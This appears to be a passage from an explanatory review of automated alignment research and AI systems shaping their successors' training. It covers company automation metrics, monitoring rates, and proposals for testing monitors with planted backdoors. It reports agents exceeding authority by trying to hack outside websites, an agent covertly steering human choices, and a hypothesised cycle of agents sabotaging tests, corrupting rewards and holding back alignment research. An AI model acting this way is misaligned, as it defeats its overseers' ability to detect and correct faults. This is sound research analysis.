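The experiments support parts of this argument. When the score left out harmless requests, the agents' errors were concentrated on those requests. Agents working on the same fault also tended to choose the same approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% used preference training. In one test on jailbreaks, five agents each started from a different human idea, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The agents may have converged because they share parameters, but they also read the same literature survey and each other's results, which could have had the same effect.

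Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, and conducted and judged the audits of the small models. If they share a blind spot, these checks would not reveal it. Prasad and colleagues tested for this kind of problem by having GLM-5.2, which is from a different family than any of their agents, judge all the runs again. It agreed with the two original judges in 93.5% and 96.4% of cases. This is reassuring about cheating that a judge can recognize from the evidence, but Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about errors that no available judge would recognize.

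The good results on unseen tests count against a broader pessimism about automated alignment research, but not against this argument, which concerns faults that nobody can measure reliably. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to measurable faults. In a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that whether a fix works is determined by an objective benchmark rather than a fallible human. The paper refers more cautiously to evaluations that people specify in advance. Fallible people still choose those evaluations, and the failure of single benchmarks shows how much that choice matters.

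Bowkis and colleagues expect a further problem once agents also design the measures, because a flaw in a measure would then affect all the work that optimizes it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can design such measures. They had Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, build benchmarks of research skill and revise them over ten rounds.

Without human direction, Muse Spark produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, leaving almost no room to distinguish better models. Detailed human instructions and a selection of sources led to a harder benchmark. Opus 5 scored 65.9 on a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers made with these, compared with 83.1 when the human direction was a single sentence. Automated review caught serious faults in some drafts, including answers left in the task files and a reference to a textbook chapter for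 which the agent had saved only a university homepage. But Muse Spark was also the reviewer, so it could have missed the kinds of faults it was prone to make. The experiment had only one run without human direction and did not involve measures of alignment, which may be harder to design.

### Beyond a single layer

Bowkis and colleagues present a hypothetical model, not an experiment, in which each generation of agents works with people to align the next and judge whether it is safe to use. An undetected error could leave the new system misaligned, and that system would then help produce the evidence used to judge its own successor.

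Neither the Opus 4.8 version that Sonnet 5 trained nor the small models went on to design another model's training, so none of the experiments in this section reached a second layer. RSI-Dojo comes closer, since its models learned to do post-training from other models, but its scores measure how well they do it, not what goals they pass on. To measure what carries over from one designer to the next, researchers could give Sonnet 5 a known fault, let it train a successor, and then let that successor train another. They would need to measure the fault at each step with tests that none of the designers could see or change.

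## What has been observed inside AI companies

Experiments with a single layer do not show how far companies already let AI systems design the training of their successors. The companies publish some relevant figures, but most measure how much work AI agents do, not how much of the training method the agents choose.

### Measures of how much work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

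Two other measures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives newer values for both. All the figures in the table are the companies' own.

| Measure | Value | How the company counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in November | Share of lines merged into the company's codebase |
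| Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Ratings based on Slack messages and other internal records |
| Anthropic's AI research in which Claude at least collaborates | Over 90% in August 2026 | The same ratings |
| Agent time at OpenAI for each human workday | 3.1 workdays in August 2026, 5.7 in November | Total running time of agents in the research organisation, in eight-hour days |

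Lines of code and running time measure quantity. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The index comes closer to measuring who does the work, but Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

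An average also doesn't show whether AI leads any line of research from start to finish, which matters most for a chain. Suppose a company has 100 equally large lines of research. Claude could lead 26% of the tasks in each, with people doing or closely directing the rest, or it could lead every task in 26 of them and none in the others. The average is 26% in both cases, but Claude leads entire lines of research only in the second. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report each kind of task separately and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

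The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

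Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details could help other companies speed up, which would worsen the risks.

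### What models supply and what people decide

Models already contribute to every main part of a training method. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they write most of the research code, generate and filter pretraining text, and supply the reward signal in post-training. AI agents also generate data and environments for testing other models, then filter and summarise the results.

A language model becomes a designer when it decides what to reward, which data to use or which tests count. When a company's researchers choose a model to grade answers, the researchers are still the designers, and any bias in the grader adds to their design gap.

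At OpenAI, models still do little of the high-level research planning. The company sorted the text its coding agents produced by type of research work. Every type grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. People set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

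Anthropic describes a case in which its agents designed every experiment themselves. They worked on the problem that Burns and colleagues studied, training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the performance gap in a week, while the agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

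Anthropic also tested whether models can judge what to try next. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and the later Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The test is evidence that the later model improved on the earlier one, but much weaker evidence that either has better judgement than researchers, because the first set included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

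### How closely people check the work

People can correct an error between layers only if it reaches someone who recognises it. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second monitor reads records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week. About 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

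The second monitor flags one or two records in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week. Human reviewers see about one record in every one to two million. That figure covers only dedicated safety review. Engineers also direct their own agents and read some of the code those agents write, although Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service.

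Monitors of this kind look for harmful or undesirable actions, but an agent could write a reward that slightly favours overconfident answers without doing anything that looks like misconduct.

An AI system may influence a decision even when a person formally makes it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which an AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option. The human participants chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not report how often participants would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the influence is unclear. But if a company's leaders approve a training run based on options and summaries that an AI system prepared, the system may have shaped their choice.

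### Whether behaviour persists between versions

These company accounts measure the growth of automation but do not track any particular trait from one model to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that behaviour is likely to persist across models. The most direct route is training data generated by the earlier model. A company may run a model on problems with checkable answers, then train the next model on the successful answers and written reasoning. Text on the internet about how Claude or ChatGPT behaves could have a similar effect, though later training might remove much of it.

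Forethought argues that this data can pass on values as well as skill, even though companies select it for correct answers. It cites experiments in which a student model acquired a teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. Subliminal learning suggests the same. Forethought adds that training on a model's answers teaches the successor to be the kind of character that would give them, which is close to Evans's explanation of emergent misalignment. This doesn't mean that traits grow from one model to the next, and in the chains that Roe and colleagues ran, most traits faded or stayed level.

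Behaviour can also persist because people preserve it. OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o because users had grown attached to its manner. Other companies' software may depend on a model refusing certain requests. Changing a company's document on how its models should behave requires agreement from many teams and means giving up rules tested in billions of conversations.

A fixed document of this kind can help keep a chain of models from drifting, but it also preserves any mistakes written into it. Forethought is particularly concerned about a period of very rapid progress, when people under pressure might keep training each new model to follow rules written for a much less capable one. They could ask an AI system to help rewrite the rules, but a misaligned system could sabotage the rewrite. Forethought recommends preparing alternative rules, training data and tests in advance.

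How easily developers can change a behaviour probably depends on the kind of behaviour. Forethought expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be fairly easy to change, because developers can write training data against them, but thinks abstract attitudes and goals could be much harder to change quickly. Bakman and colleagues removed privacy failures with 50 examples, which fits the first part of this claim. The second part, which matters more for inherited goals, remains a conjecture.

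Company experience cannot yet settle whether goal errors compound or correct themselves, partly because the chains of AI systems designing their successors' training are still short. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026, so few models can have come from a process in which AI systems led much of the work. The time between models may now be shrinking. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each helped to build the next, people had only weeks to find a fault in one model before it could spread to the next.

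Human intervention also hides how much of a fault training passes on by itself. Suppose training passes on 90% of a fault and developers then remove half of that. Someone comparing the finished models would see a carryover factor of 0.45, but the factor would rise to 0.9 if people stopped intervening.

Companies can report only the faults that somebody noticed. Pistillo and colleagues mention that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from a model its researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A test that misses a fault of that size cannot show whether a successor inherited it. Reported faults could also make compounding look more common than it is, since people are more likely to notice a fault that grows than one that fades.

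### Two accounts of how misalignment could compound

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic says that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound if AI systems design and develop their successors themselves, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. This is one of three futures the company considers. It suggests that models in this future might instead be aligned and capable enough to find new solutions, or wise enough to stop if they could not. Anthropic calls this one of the things it is least certain about, and adds that people may be unable to build the tools to tell which outcome is happening.

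Anthropic's statement doesn't specify a mechanism, and errors need not compound just because models build other models.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a mechanism they call a misalignment cycle. A misaligned agent working on AI research could corrupt the data or the reward model that shapes its successor, or hold back research on alignment. It could also sabotage the tests, so that the company misses the problem and gives the successor the same kind of work. Each generation would then inherit the previous one's misalignment and be more capable, so the damage could grow even with a carryover factor of 1.

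The cycle requires an agent that wants its successor to share its goals and knows how to achieve this. Pistillo and colleagues support the first condition only indirectly, with incidents in which agents exceeded their authority by trying to hack outside companies and government websites. Those incidents don't show agents trying to shape a successor. As for the second condition, the weak forecasts of training results described earlier suggest that current models would struggle to instil a chosen goal reliably. Sabotaging a test may be easier, and it could let through accidental errors as well as deliberate ones.

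How soon the cycle could begin depends on what people hand over to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the 26% figure that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as safety assessments. This does not follow from the figure, because a person still supervises and approves work at the "leads" level, and the same report finds that people keep the decisions to proceed or stop. The report also says companies expect that between 2027 and 2028, AI systems will develop their successors without any human involvement. OpenAI's stated target for March 2028, however, is an automated researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

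Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant known flaws in their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They also want companies to report how long people take to act. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden rise in warnings could cause much longer delays. At Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 flagged cases would take almost two years, although reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency.

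Apollo Research has tested some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors with planted failures. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who are supposed to catch what the monitors miss.
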